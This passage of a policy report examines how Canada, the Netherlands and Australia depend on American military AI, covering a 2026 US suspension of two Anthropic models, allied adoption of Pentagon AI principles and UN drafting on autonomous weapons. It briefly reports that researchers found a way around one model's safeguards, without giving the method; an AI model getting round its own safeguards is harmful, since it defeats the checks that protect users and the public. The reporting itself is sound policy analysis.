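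A domestic model still depends on foreign hardware. Gupta describes South Korea's $75 billion programme, whose national model runs on Nvidia chips leased from Korean cloud companies. India has installed more than 38,000 specialised AI processors, all foreign, and 90 per cent of its AI computing still takes place on American servers. Canada has announced a computing strategy worth £1.1 billion, by RUSI's conversion, and will probably have to fill its data centres with much the same chips. Owning chips is still an improvement on renting a model, because the chips keep working if a foreign government changes its policy, while a rented model may not. But the owner can still run short when it needs more chips.

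A government that has put money and prestige into one national company will also find it awkward to reject that company's bid, so it loses some of the competition that makes a tender useful. Canada would need to write the same performance figures into Cohere's contracts as into any other supplier's.

### The withdrawal of two American models in June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and gave a preview version to about 50 partners through Project Glasswing. By 2 June those partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was admitting about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the preview's successor, but its safeguards divert dangerous questions to less capable models.

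| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | An executive order asks AI companies to submit new models for government testing, voluntarily, for 30 days before release |
| 12 June | The US Commerce Department requires a licence for any foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5; Anthropic begins disabling both for everyone |
| 26 June | The department exempts selected partners for Mythos 5, all of them American |
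| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns for users worldwide; Anthropic is still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 |

The US government acted after researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive covered every foreign national, including the company's foreign staff. Anthropic argued that the flaw was narrow and that other public models could do the same things, but it complied. It had no quick way to separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched the two models off for everyone.

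The order's legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department treated access to a model over the internet as an export. Three of the department's published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, had treated remote use of cloud software differently, and Congress was still considering a bill to give it power over such access. One of the legal grounds concerned military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, yet the licence requirement applied to all foreigners. An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada went to court over the order. If an allied ministry had asked its lawyers in May whether Washington could stop it from using a rented model, they would probably have given a reassuring answer.

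Contract terms would not have helped much. Gupta's ban on unilateral withdrawal during a conflict would bind the company, but a company cannot promise to disobey its own government. At most it can promise notice, a refund or help switching to another product. Microsoft has gone a little further with its European customers, pledging to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Such a pledge would have been little use in Anthropic's case, because a lawsuit takes months and Anthropic had only hours.

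### Which governments lost access

Australia lost access to Mythos. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reported that the order came within two weeks of Australian security agencies gaining access to the preview, and that they had not regained it when Fable returned in July. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, said only that it was working with American and other partners on the implications. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the US government on restoring access for international partners.

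For Canada the evidence is less direct. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, had announced on 2 June that the government was part of Project Glasswing (Global News, 2026). Reevely and Osman (2026), in *Anthropic gives Canada’s national cybersecurity agency access to Mythos model*, identified the agency as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. Geist describes Canada as having had that access before the shutdown. TechSpot, a technology news site, reported that the order cut off Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, the United States' partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, without warning. On 14 June the prime minister, Mark Carney, said the restrictions showed the danger of relying too much on a few American providers (Fortune, 2026).

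The Netherlands had a stake through the EU. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had been invited to join Glasswing, but that Anthropic told it after the order that it would not get in. Two American companies, Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept the older preview throughout. Dutch politicians were among those who called frontier AI "critical infrastructure" that their countries needed to control better, according to Tom's Hardware.

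The episode affected American users as well as allies, so it was not a measure aimed at them. Parts of the US National Security Agency also lost Mythos 5 (Defense One, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026), and a minister told the British parliament that both models were unavailable in the United States too (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But American organisations regained Mythos 5 sooner, on 26 June, while Australia was still waiting in July.

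The practical damage to allied forces was probably small. Canada and Australia had used the preview for about ten days, to look for software flaws rather than choose targets, and every other Anthropic model kept working. Their governments worry more that it could happen again. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement, and OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models that same month at the US government's request. In August, Adam Conner argued in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the framework for testing new models was voluntary in name only. The government had still not published the framework in October, when Conner wrote in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that one of the unknowns was whether it stops companies from sharing models with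 foreign governments.

One sign suggests it may have made companies more cautious. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic released the model to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing, although similar American bodies did get it. The institute had tested both June models before their release. If the best government testers outside the United States cannot see a model early, a smaller ally is unlikely to.

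### Compete on deployment or build at home

The June order revived an older argument about how much AI a middle power needs to own. McDonald, Attridge and MacEachern think that Britain and Canada should stop worrying about having the largest models. They argue that a model close to the frontier is good enough for most purposes, including many military ones, though not for some military tasks in which milliseconds count. In their view, a country that uses such a model in its shipyards and headquarters will gain more than one with a slightly better model in a laboratory. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, interviewed the Oxford professor Sandra Wachter after the order. Wachter similarly doubts that closing a gap of only a few percentage points is worth an all-out race, and would rather see Europe develop smaller models that run on less hardware.

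Gupta thinks that such strategies achieve little as long as the underlying technology is foreign. A ministry may know exactly what its software produces and still have no control over chip shipments, foreign subpoenas or overnight updates. The problem extends beyond AI models. In 2022, by Gupta's account, Ukrainian sea drones heading for Russian ships in Crimea lost their connection because Elon Musk, whose company runs the Starlink satellite network, had decided not to activate it there. In 2026 the American company Planet Labs withheld satellite images of Iran at the White House's request. Nolan quotes an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, which leaves few alternatives.

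Both sides are partly right, depending on the kind of purchase. The June order would not have affected a logistics program running on one of Anthropic's older models, which supports the case for deployment. That case is much weaker for tasks that need the best model available, such as the one for which Canada and Australia had joined Glasswing. Gupta's warning applies most strongly to platforms such as the F-35, because nobody can swap a fighter's software for a rival's. Models are easier to replace than aircraft, and the Pentagon had another supplier the same day it dropped Anthropic.

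A middle power could use that difference by buying targeting and planning software that works with more than one model, and by testing the second model before it is needed. The second model should not come from another American company, since the same government can restrict both, as OpenAI's limited release showed. Geist rules out Chinese models, which leaves a domestic model, a European one or an open model that the forces run on their own machines. It might perform worse, but testing would show the forces by how much, and they could decide in advance which tasks to stop if they had to fall back on it.

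Some governments want to go further and build their own models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes a British coalition, including the arms makers BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK, that plans a fully sovereign frontier model. Lord Tarassenko, a senior adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, told the House of Lords that Britain could train a sovereign model for millions of pounds, not billions of dollars. That may be true of a useful model, but probably not of one that matches Mythos. A ministry that needs a model that capable would still have to buy it from the United States.

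In the same debate, the British minister argued instead for owning some technology that other countries cannot do without. Of the three countries here, the Netherlands comes closest because of its position in chipmaking equipment. But threatening to withhold those machines to get better terms on a drone would damage a Dutch industry and anger an ally the Dutch forces depend on, so it is hard to imagine a procurement officer ever doing it.

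Canada has no comparable product, and Geist proposes that it bargain through trade instead. The United States confirmed in the summer of 2026 that it would not renew its trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, which could mean years of negotiation. Geist wants Ottawa to demand that Canadian firms face the same security requirements as American ones, with no exclusion by nationality, or, failing that, to demand priority over other allies for access to new models. The promise would come from Washington itself, so it would address a part of the problem that no supplier contract can. However, trade agreements usually allow national security exceptions, and the Commerce Department cited national security in June.

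## Rules taken over from allies

Allies influence a country's rules because forces that fight together need common procedures to share target lists, communications and headquarters. Canada, the Netherlands and Australia have fought most of their recent wars in coalitions led by the United States. Their officers are therefore used to working from texts that Americans wrote or helped to write, including those on military AI.

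### How fighting together spreads rules

NATO publishes operating doctrine for its members, including a common procedure for choosing and approving targets. A government can adopt a NATO standard with reservations or decline it, but a small force that expects to serve under a NATO headquarters has good reason to teach its officers the common procedure from the start. Canada is even more closely integrated with the United States, and the two countries have run the air defence of North America through a joint command, NORAD, since 1958.

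NATO plans also lead to national documents. In May 2023 NATO members approved a concept for "multi-domain operations", which combine land, sea, air, space and cyber forces. The Netherlands puts the concept into practice partly through its defence ministry's AI strategy of the same year. When NATO revised its AI strategy in 2024, it called for measurable steps to bring AI into members' forces through its defence planning process, in which allies agree what each will provide. It also called for "growing interoperability between all AI systems". An army that promises NATO a unit with AI tools will probably choose tools that work with the American ones.

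### What happened to one American principle

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Traceability is the most useful of these to a country that borrows or buys its AI, because it concerns who can find out how a system works. *A Closer Look*, published by JAIC, the Pentagon's AI office at the time, gives the full wording of the principle. Relevant staff must have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it was developed, and the methods, data sources, design procedure and documentation must be transparent and open to audit.

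NATO published six principles of responsible use in October 2021, in the summary of its first AI strategy. Four of the six closely follow American principles. NATO's traceability principle leaves out most of the detail in the American version, and the Dutch and Canadian defence departments then treated it in quite different ways.

| Text | What it provides | Compared with the American wording |
|---|---|---|
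| JAIC, 2020 | Staff understand the system; they can audit its methods, data sources and design documents | The original |
| NATO, 2021 | AI is "appropriately understandable and transparent"; NATO or its members verify it | Adds explainability; drops the audit, the design documents and the people who must understand |
| Dutch Ministry of Defence, 2023 | The ministry will develop standards for auditing algorithms and document how they work | Has audit and documentation, as work still to do |
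| Canadian Department of National Defence, 2024 | The department will work with allies on standards such as NATO's principles | Refers to NATO's list |

NATO changed some of the wording, for example by shortening "data sources" to "sources". The shorter version suits an alliance of countries with very different AI programmes, but it gives an officer a much weaker basis for asking an ally for test data.

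The Dutch wording may owe more to events at home than to Washington. An internal Dutch Ministry of Defence note from May 2023 records that officials updated the draft after the first REAIM summit. They also brought it closer to the report of the Brouwer commission, which had investigated an army unit that collected data on Dutch citizens without a legal basis. That recent affair gave the ministry its own reasons to want algorithms it could audit.

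Canada mostly adopted the principles by reference. *Line of Effort 3*, the ethics chapter of Canada's 2024 strategy, cites them as an example of the standards Canada will help develop and integrate. The department also wants to encourage outside suppliers to adopt AI principles.

The allies changed other parts of the American list. NATO put lawfulness first and mentioned human rights law as well as humanitarian law. It also added "appropriate human-machine interaction" to the principle of governability. But the Pentagon had required the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves, while NATO asked for the ability to "take steps", such as deactivation.

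NATO described the principles as a baseline that leaves national and international obligations untouched, so Canada may keep its stricter wording on lethal force. NATO (2022) set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board where allies work out how to apply the principles. The 2024 revision of NATO's AI strategy repeated all six by name and added plans for testing, including a network of test centres. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) noted that the full document was not public and that the summary gave few details. *Policy Implications of the Military AI Responsibility Contextualization Framework*, by the Dutch researchers Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), describes the principles as a general framework for ethical problems and proposes a way to fit responsibility to the context.

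### Australia's route outside NATO

Australia had no part in writing NATO's principles, but it works closely with the United States through other arrangements. The best known is AUKUS, a partnership with the United States and Britain that covers AI and autonomy as well as nuclear-powered submarines. In April 2023 the three countries flew a mixed group of drones over a British army training area to find and track military vehicles. They exchanged AI models between their aircraft and retrained some of the models during the flight. Later that year their defence ministers announced common algorithms for the P-8A, a maritime patrol aircraft that all three fly. The algorithms help crews process sonar buoy data when hunting submarines.

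The published results of this work are mostly trials, and trials can settle practical questions before anyone writes a rule. If Australian crews get used to exchanging models with American aircraft, Australia will need legal reviews fast enough to cover models retrained in flight. AUKUS does not guarantee access, since the American order of June 2026 cut off Australia along with everyone else.

Australia shares a more general set of commitments with Canada and the Netherlands. In February 2023, at the first REAIM summit in The Hague, the United States presented a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It revised the text after talks with other governments, and all three countries had endorsed it by November. The declaration isn't legally binding, but endorsing states agree, among other things, to review weapons for legality, have senior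 officials oversee high-consequence uses, test systems throughout their lives, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways.

The declaration also restored the parts of traceability that NATO had dropped, including audit, data sources and documentation. Canada and the Netherlands therefore accepted more detail from the American declaration than from NATO. But the declaration may allow audits only by the developing state's own staff. If so, a Dutch officer who wanted to know how an American system picked a target would still have to ask the Americans.

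### Where allies' rules differ

Allies that share principles may still disagree about using a particular bomb, partly because the United States has stayed out of several treaties that the three countries have joined. American lawyers also take a wider view of what qualifies as a military target. The Pentagon's law of war manual counts objects that sustain an enemy's war effort as targets, such as oil the enemy sells to pay its fighters. Many European lawyers want a closer link to the fighting. Software that sorts buildings into lawful and unlawful targets has to follow one of these views.

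Governments have dealt with such differences before. The cluster munitions convention lets members fight alongside states that still use these weapons. Members may not use the weapons themselves, and they may not expressly request their use when they alone choose the munition. Canada's 2014 law interprets this exception broadly, letting Canadian officers on exchange direct operations in which an ally uses cluster munitions. Campaigners objected that this weakened the ban. Any treaty on autonomous weapons that American allies joined would probably need a similar clause, which would attract similar objections.

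A government can impose a national caveat, a restriction on what its troops may do under foreign command. Allies imposed dozens of these in Afghanistan. In an air campaign, the usual safeguard is the "red card holder", an officer in the coalition's operations centre who can refuse targets assigned to their own country's aircraft.

A country needs good information about a target to make proper use of its red card, the right to refuse a coalition strike. In June 2015 Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in the Iraqi town of Hawija, and the explosion killed at least 70 civilians. A Dutch commission of inquiry concluded in 2025 that the forces had relied on American intelligence and had too little insight of their own into the danger to civilians. AI was not to blame, but software that nominates targets could easily repeat the problem faster.

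### A target from an ally's software

Suppose a coalition uses American targeting software, which marks a house at the edge of a village as an armed group's command post, with a confidence score of 87 per cent. The nearest free aircraft are two Dutch F-35s. An American officer puts the house on the target list and asks the Dutch to strike it.

The Dutch red card holder and a legal adviser see the location, a satellite image and the score. Some of the evidence comes from intercepted phone calls that the United States will not share. Before they agree, they need answers to a few questions:

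- What did the software detect that makes the house a military target?
- How old is the latest image, and who has gone in or out since?
- Who lives in the house and next to it?
- Which version of the model produced the score, and did anyone test that version on villages like this one?

The score does not settle any of these questions. Even if testers have found it accurate, about 13 in every 100 houses with this score are not command posts, and it does not take into account the family next door. Under humanitarian law, those who decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, so the Dutch cannot leave verification to the American officer. They could accept the target, refuse it, or agree only if the pilots confirm certain details with their own sensors.

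Time pressure makes this harder. If the software proposes 40 targets a day for Dutch aircraft and a proper check takes half an hour, one team can check 16 in an eight-hour shift. The red card holder then has to approve the other 24 without a proper check or send them back. Refusals may lead the coalition's planners to regard Dutch aircraft as unreliable.

An Australian crew would face the same legal questions, and an Accountable Officer would also have to answer for the software's risks. The people who know those risks work for the Pentagon or its contractor, so the officer may have to rely on a summary of their test results, and could reasonably limit the software to suggesting where Australian analysts should look. In 2024, Canada told its operational authorities to check that allied AI fits Canadian law and policy, which would lead to much the same questions.

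The Dutch or Australians can use a red card to refuse to bomb a house, which keeps their own crews from making a mistake. An American aircraft can still bomb it, so the red card doesn't protect the people inside.

### When Washington changes its own rules

The main American text on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued it in November 2012. The current version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. When it announced the 2023 update, the department called itself a "transparent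 global leader" in responsible policy.

Allies benefit from these procedures without having written them. A munition designed under the directive has limits on where it can operate and a way to stop it, and a Dutch or Australian buyer gets both.

The Pentagon, now also called the Department of War, changed its priorities in an AI strategy of 9 January 2026. It told staff to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). The department wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release, and created a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. It also ordered its AI office to bring existing AI guidance into line with the strategy. Defense One (2026) counted responsible AI among the "blockers" that the strategy aims to remove.

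The 30-day target could affect allies before any new directive does. If an American targeting system gets a new model every 30 days, Dutch and Australian officers who use the targets it nominates would need new test results just as often.

In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump ordered the defence secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and then to review it every year. Trump wants military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. This keeps part of the old governability principle. The list omits traceability, although the memorandum does call for rigorous testing.

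A week later the Democratic senator Gallego (2026) warned Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rushed rewrite could lead to friendly fire against allied troops or harm to civilians in countries that host American forces. Those countries might then restrict American bases or flights, and an enemy might provoke an incident to make them do so. Gallego asked whether and how often the Pentagon briefs allies on autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory.

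The deadline passed, and as of 26 September the administration had still not published a new directive, according to Tan's (2026) *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that cites the Washington Post. Congress was considering its own rules in two committee bills, neither of which was certain to pass. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the House committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to update the directive, while the Senate committee's version is more detailed.

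Meanwhile the Pentagon pressed on with autonomous weapons. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it should begin operating by 1 October 2027. A memo of 30 November set dates for guidance to the forces, talks with Congress and the nomination of a commander. None of the milestones Vincent lists is a new directive.

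Without a new text, allied governments have had little to respond to in public. They also have some reason to keep quiet, since an ally that criticises a draft may lose the chance to influence it. But a Dutch ministry ordering American uncrewed aircraft this winter cannot know which American rules will govern the aircraft's design when they arrive.

### Whether small allies get a say

The case for alignment is that it gives small allies a vote. NATO decides by consensus, so Canada or the Netherlands could have blocked the 2021 principles, and the final list differs from the Pentagon's on important points such as human rights law. The published texts do not identify the governments that asked for those changes. Common standards also save small ministries a great deal of work. Without them, Canada would have had no list to refer to in 2024.

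The sceptics can answer that allies mostly edited a finished text. NATO published its principles 20 months after the Pentagon, and Australia endorsed a declaration that American officials had drafted. The agreed wording is also vague enough to leave practice up to whoever owns the software. The Dutch red card holder cannot use a phrase such as "appropriately understandable" to obtain the intercepted phone calls or the name of the model version.

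The sceptics have the better argument about operations, but NATO's need for consensus protects the texts themselves, an advantage allies perhaps did not plan for. Washington can rewrite its own directive alone, but it needs the agreement of Canada, the Netherlands and the other members to change NATO's principles. A Dutch official can therefore keep citing commitments that began as American ones even if the Pentagon drops them.

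Allies can also set conditions on their own territory. American marines train in northern Australia every year, and American aircraft use bases there. Canberra could ask the United States for notice of any autonomous weapon it brings in, and for the test results before anyone launches it. Gallego's warning about bases and overflight suggests Washington would have reason to listen.

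## How the Dutch chair drafted the UN text, 2024 to 2026

In NATO, the Netherlands edited principles that had begun as American ones. At the UN, a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, wrote the draft, and the United States and all other countries had to propose changes to it. He chaired the GGE for 30 formal days between 2024 and 2026. On 4 September 2026, the parties to the weapons convention adopted the group's report by consensus, including a set of elements for a possible instrument. By then, the United States and Russia had removed several provisions that had wide support.

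### A draft that changed every few months

In the first session of 2024, states submitted proposals much as they had in earlier years. The chair, In den Bosch, combined them into a single draft, the rolling text, which the group worked on for the next two and a half years instead of rival papers. According to a United Nations transcript, he later told the committee preparing the review conference that this change had moved delegations from stating political positions to discussing legal, military and technical details. The UN produces these transcripts by speech recognition, so their general meaning is more reliable than their exact wording.

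The GGE on LAWS treated nothing as agreed until everything was, so a delegation could accept a sentence provisionally and reopen it later. This made early progress easier but put off the hardest bargaining until the end.

In den Bosch divided the text into five boxes:

1. what a lethal autonomous weapon system is
2. which law applies
3. prohibitions, and human judgement and control
4. precautions over a weapon's life, such as legal review and testing
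5. responsibility and accountability

Because each box covered one subject, In den Bosch could rewrite one overnight and leave the others alone. According to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, delegations at the March 2026 session read the whole text from Monday to Wednesday. In den Bosch sent out new versions of the first three boxes on Wednesday night, and the group spent Thursday and Friday on two of them.

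He also held informal consultations, in the evenings during session weeks and online between sessions. Some were only for the convention's parties, and others were for observers, including campaign groups. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (Acheson, 2026) describes one held for observers on 28 January 2026. A few states also lent him diplomats as "friends of the chair", who he explained in a briefing (Government of the Netherlands, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*) collected views from delegations and capitals for him. A chair from a middle-sized foreign ministry could hardly have kept in touch with 128 governments alone.

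The main versions, several of them listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) and by UNODA (2026), were:

| Date | Text |
|---|---|
| 26 July 2024 | Early rolling text, before the second session of 2024 |
| 26 November 2024 | Updated text for the March 2025 session |
| 5–6 March 2025 | New versions of Boxes I to III, during the session |
| 12 May 2025 | Updated text |
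| 3–4 September 2025 | New version of Box I and further suggestions, during the session |
| 18 December 2025 | Full text for the March 2026 session |
| 5 June 2026 | Full text without boxes |
| 7 July 2026 | Draft final report, containing the June text |
| 11 August 2026 | Chair's suggested changes, for informal talks |
| 3 September 2026 | Revised draft report |
| 4 September 2026 | Adopted report |

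In den Bosch told delegations that he would keep strictly to the mandate and let the review conference decide what came after the group's last session. Since the mandate left the form of the instrument open, governments that opposed a treaty could work on the wording without making concessions. They could also accept the final wording and still refuse to negotiate a treaty.

The chair also had some influence through procedure. At the opening of the last session (United Nations, 2026), he refused to hold a general exchange of views because the group had the meeting room for only 30 more hours, and he limited each right of reply to two minutes. But he could not set all the terms. Russia agreed to the rules of procedure only on condition that campaign groups made no accusations against states, and it warned that any breach would reopen the question.

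### Which weapons the text covers

Delegations argued for years over Box I, which became paragraph 25 of the report. They disagreed about whether to leave out existing defensive weapons, what part a human operator has to play, and whether "lethal" excludes weapons that only destroy objects.

In den Bosch recorded the outcome in a formal meeting on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. Whether the paragraph covers a system depends on what the system is capable of. Some delegations had wanted this to depend on the designer's purpose or the system's primary function, but the group did not adopt their proposals. In den Bosch also explained that if the people planning an attack have picked out a particular formation, they have chosen a specific group of targets. If they give the system only a category, and it decides which objects in that category to attack, the system is covered.

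For example, the description would by implication exclude a munition that a crew launches at one column of tanks it has found, but it would cover the same munition if the crew set it to search for any tank in a valley. It would also cover Harpy, the radar-hunting drone whose status the Dutch advisers had left unclear in 2021.

The text's broad description probably also covers the Goalkeeper, the ship's gun that Dutch ministers feared a broad definition might outlaw. But the text avoids outlawing it by prohibiting only weapons or uses that cannot comply with humanitarian law, and a navy can use a Goalkeeper lawfully at sea.

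### Human judgement and control

The group's wording on the role of people changed several times. In July 2024 it was "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement", as quoted in Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024). By May 2025 it was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Neither version used "meaningful", the Dutch government's word for the control it wanted.

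In den Bosch gave delegations a background paper and a list of questions to find out what they meant by "control", which appear in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. One question was whether people may exercise control indirectly in some situations, for instance before the weapon selects a target. Another was which circumstances should decide how much control people need, and when. Human Rights Watch welcomed the paper in its *Statement CCW Group Governmental Experts online consultations* (2025) and repeated its call for meaningful human control. Australia's system of control depends on the answer to the first question, because Australia places most of its controls before launch.

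Under the December 2025 text, states should ensure judgement and control through five measures:

- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, a person assesses the legal obligations, and those involved have due regard for ethical considerations.
- The people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the time, the area and the number of attacks.
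- The weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without a person's intervention, including by learning as it goes.
- People can deactivate it in time, or it can destroy or disable itself.
- It stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

The second measure closely resembles the criteria for human control that Dutch ministers accepted in 2022. But the chair was combining proposals from many governments, so the similarity does not show that the idea came from the Dutch government.

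In March 2026 the United States refused to accept "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many other delegations objected. A commander who behaves conscientiously might still launch a drone that nobody can call back, so requiring care would not ensure control over what the weapon does.

Supporters of the American position argued that humanitarian law does not require human control. Pakistan answered that safeguards should be judged by whether they meet the challenges of this century, not by whether the words already appear in the law. Pakistan's argument was the better one for a group whose task was to write something new, but it could not persuade a state that did not want new obligations.

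In den Bosch kept human judgement and control in the June text but dropped the limit on targets. In August, the ICRC asked states to restore the limit in a precise form, restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature (*Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026). A tank always qualifies, but a civilian bus is a lawful target only while it carries soldiers, and it may be carrying civilians again by the time a drone finds it. The ICRC also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the draft did not include.

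At the last session the wording became "control and human judgment". In the new order, "human" describes only the judgment. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier version but accepted this one because the text made clear that people exercise the control. The new wording kept both ideas while giving the United States some distance from the phrase "human control".

States have already interpreted the text narrowly. Before the report was adopted, Turkey stated for the record that the wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. A week later, Russia said that states should decide for themselves which forms of control to use. An Australian officer could reasonably conclude that Australia's system of control already satisfies the text, and a Dutch officer could reasonably conclude that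 relying on judgement at the moment of launch does too.

### Predictable and reliable weapons

The second passage, as it stood in the rolling text before December 2025, called on states to ensure that a weapon's effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for its use. A weapon is predictable if its users can foresee what it will do, and reliable if it does so consistently. It is traceable if investigators can reconstruct its actions afterwards, and explainable if people can understand why it chose a target.

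In den Bosch removed this from the December version, leaving the milder requirement that the people responsible could adequately anticipate and control the effects. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) asked him to restore the sentence, arguing that people cannot have meaningful control over a weapon without those qualities.

All four were back in the draft report of July 2026, which contained the June text. They now applied to how a weapon operates as well as to its effects. The ICRC explained that this mattered legally because humanitarian law prohibits indiscriminate attacks, and a commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will do cannot limit its effects as the law requires. The draft also called for testing in realistic and variable conditions. Under a text like this, a buyer could have cited an agreed international standard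 when asking a supplier how a munition performs in rain or among tractors.

On 2 September Mexico welcomed the return of the terms and argued that hidden bias in algorithms makes realistic tests necessary (United Nations, *6th Meeting*, 2026). Opponents said that the terms were not agreed in humanitarian law and that states had no shared interpretation of them. The chair, In den Bosch, tried to meet the objection by explaining in the next draft what each concept required. He told the group that the paragraph mattered a great deal to many delegations, but a day later all four terms had been removed.

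### The last two days

On the morning of Thursday 3 September, in den Bosch sent out the revised draft report and went through his changes, according to the United Nations transcript. One change removed a paragraph that had required states to refrain from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it is treaty language, and "should" risked making an existing duty look optional, so he left the subject to possible future negotiations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the loss. Buyers of weapons might too, because the paragraph also covered what sellers may transfer.

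Most delegations that spoke that morning wanted to stop there. Switzerland regarded the draft as a minimum and named three tests for it: whether it was legally sound, kept the two-tier approach, and gave a robust basis for further work. South Korea said the group had reached its destination.

The United States applied the Swiss tests and said the draft met the second and third well. Its delegate said the remaining work was mainly a technical exercise in stating the law correctly, since states belong to different treaties. In den Bosch, who is also a lawyer, agreed that the law had to be right but warned against too much zeal. Russia also welcomed the draft and asked for fine-tuning.

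At the same time, the United States had formally asked at least six countries to support its position on the text, according to *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026). A senior diplomat said the US position had hardened over six months and that Washington wanted something closer to guidelines than a treaty. Russia, India and Turkey took a similar view.

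The group held no formal meeting on Friday morning. That afternoon, Robert in den Bosch recorded the understandings on paragraph 25, then asked the parties to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline, and return at 7.30 in the evening. They finished in the early hours of Saturday, but the report is dated Friday, 4 September.

The Washington Post published the fullest account of the bargaining three weeks later, based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), which summarises the Post's story, reports that American and Russian diplomats worked on the document for roughly 15 hours. Each side had about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations, and the changes came too fast for the smaller teams to follow. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI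 safeguards* (2026), another summary, adds that the UN had switched off its cameras and officials had asked campaign groups to leave.

The two foreign ministries and the UN did not respond to the newspaper. But a week after the session, Austria complained publicly that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. The main claim is therefore well supported, though nobody outside the room can say which delegation proposed which deletion.

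The Post also reported that the two countries removed a requirement that people verify targets identified by AI before an attack, but the December text had no such rule. A rule covering every target would hardly have made sense for weapons that the group itself describes as selecting and engaging targets without human intervention. The closest provision was that a person should assess the legal obligations connected with the weapon's targeting, which an officer could do before launch. The Post may have been describing a later version of that provision.

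### What the group kept and removed

The adopted set of elements, as in den Bosch summarised it for the preparatory committee, contains:

- a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems
- a statement that humanitarian law applies to them, with related prohibitions and rules
- a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, with measures for exercising them
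- measures to reduce risks at various stages of a weapon's life, based on the requirement that people can understand its use and its likely effects in different circumstances
- measures on responsibility and accountability

The text also kept legal reviews of new weapons, in paragraph 37, although Turkey said that each country conducts them according to its own obligations. The table shows the main losses and what they mean for a country that buys its weapons abroad.

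| Removed | Earlier wording | Consequence for a buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability and reliability | June 2026: targeting functions should be adequately predictable and reliable | No UN wording to cite when asking a supplier to meet a standard |
| Traceability and explainability | June 2026: part of the same requirements | No UN wording to cite when asking for event logs or for the reasons behind a target |
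| Ethical considerations | December 2025: due regard for them in the chain of command | Ethics depends on national policy |
| Review after modification | December 2025: review changes that significantly affect targeting or expected effects | National rules decide whether a software update needs a review |
| Design and development | December 2025: take the rules into account in design, development and use | More of the burden falls on the user than on the maker |
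| Manufacture and transfer (removed on 3 September) | December 2025: refrain from making or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | No specific rule for the seller |

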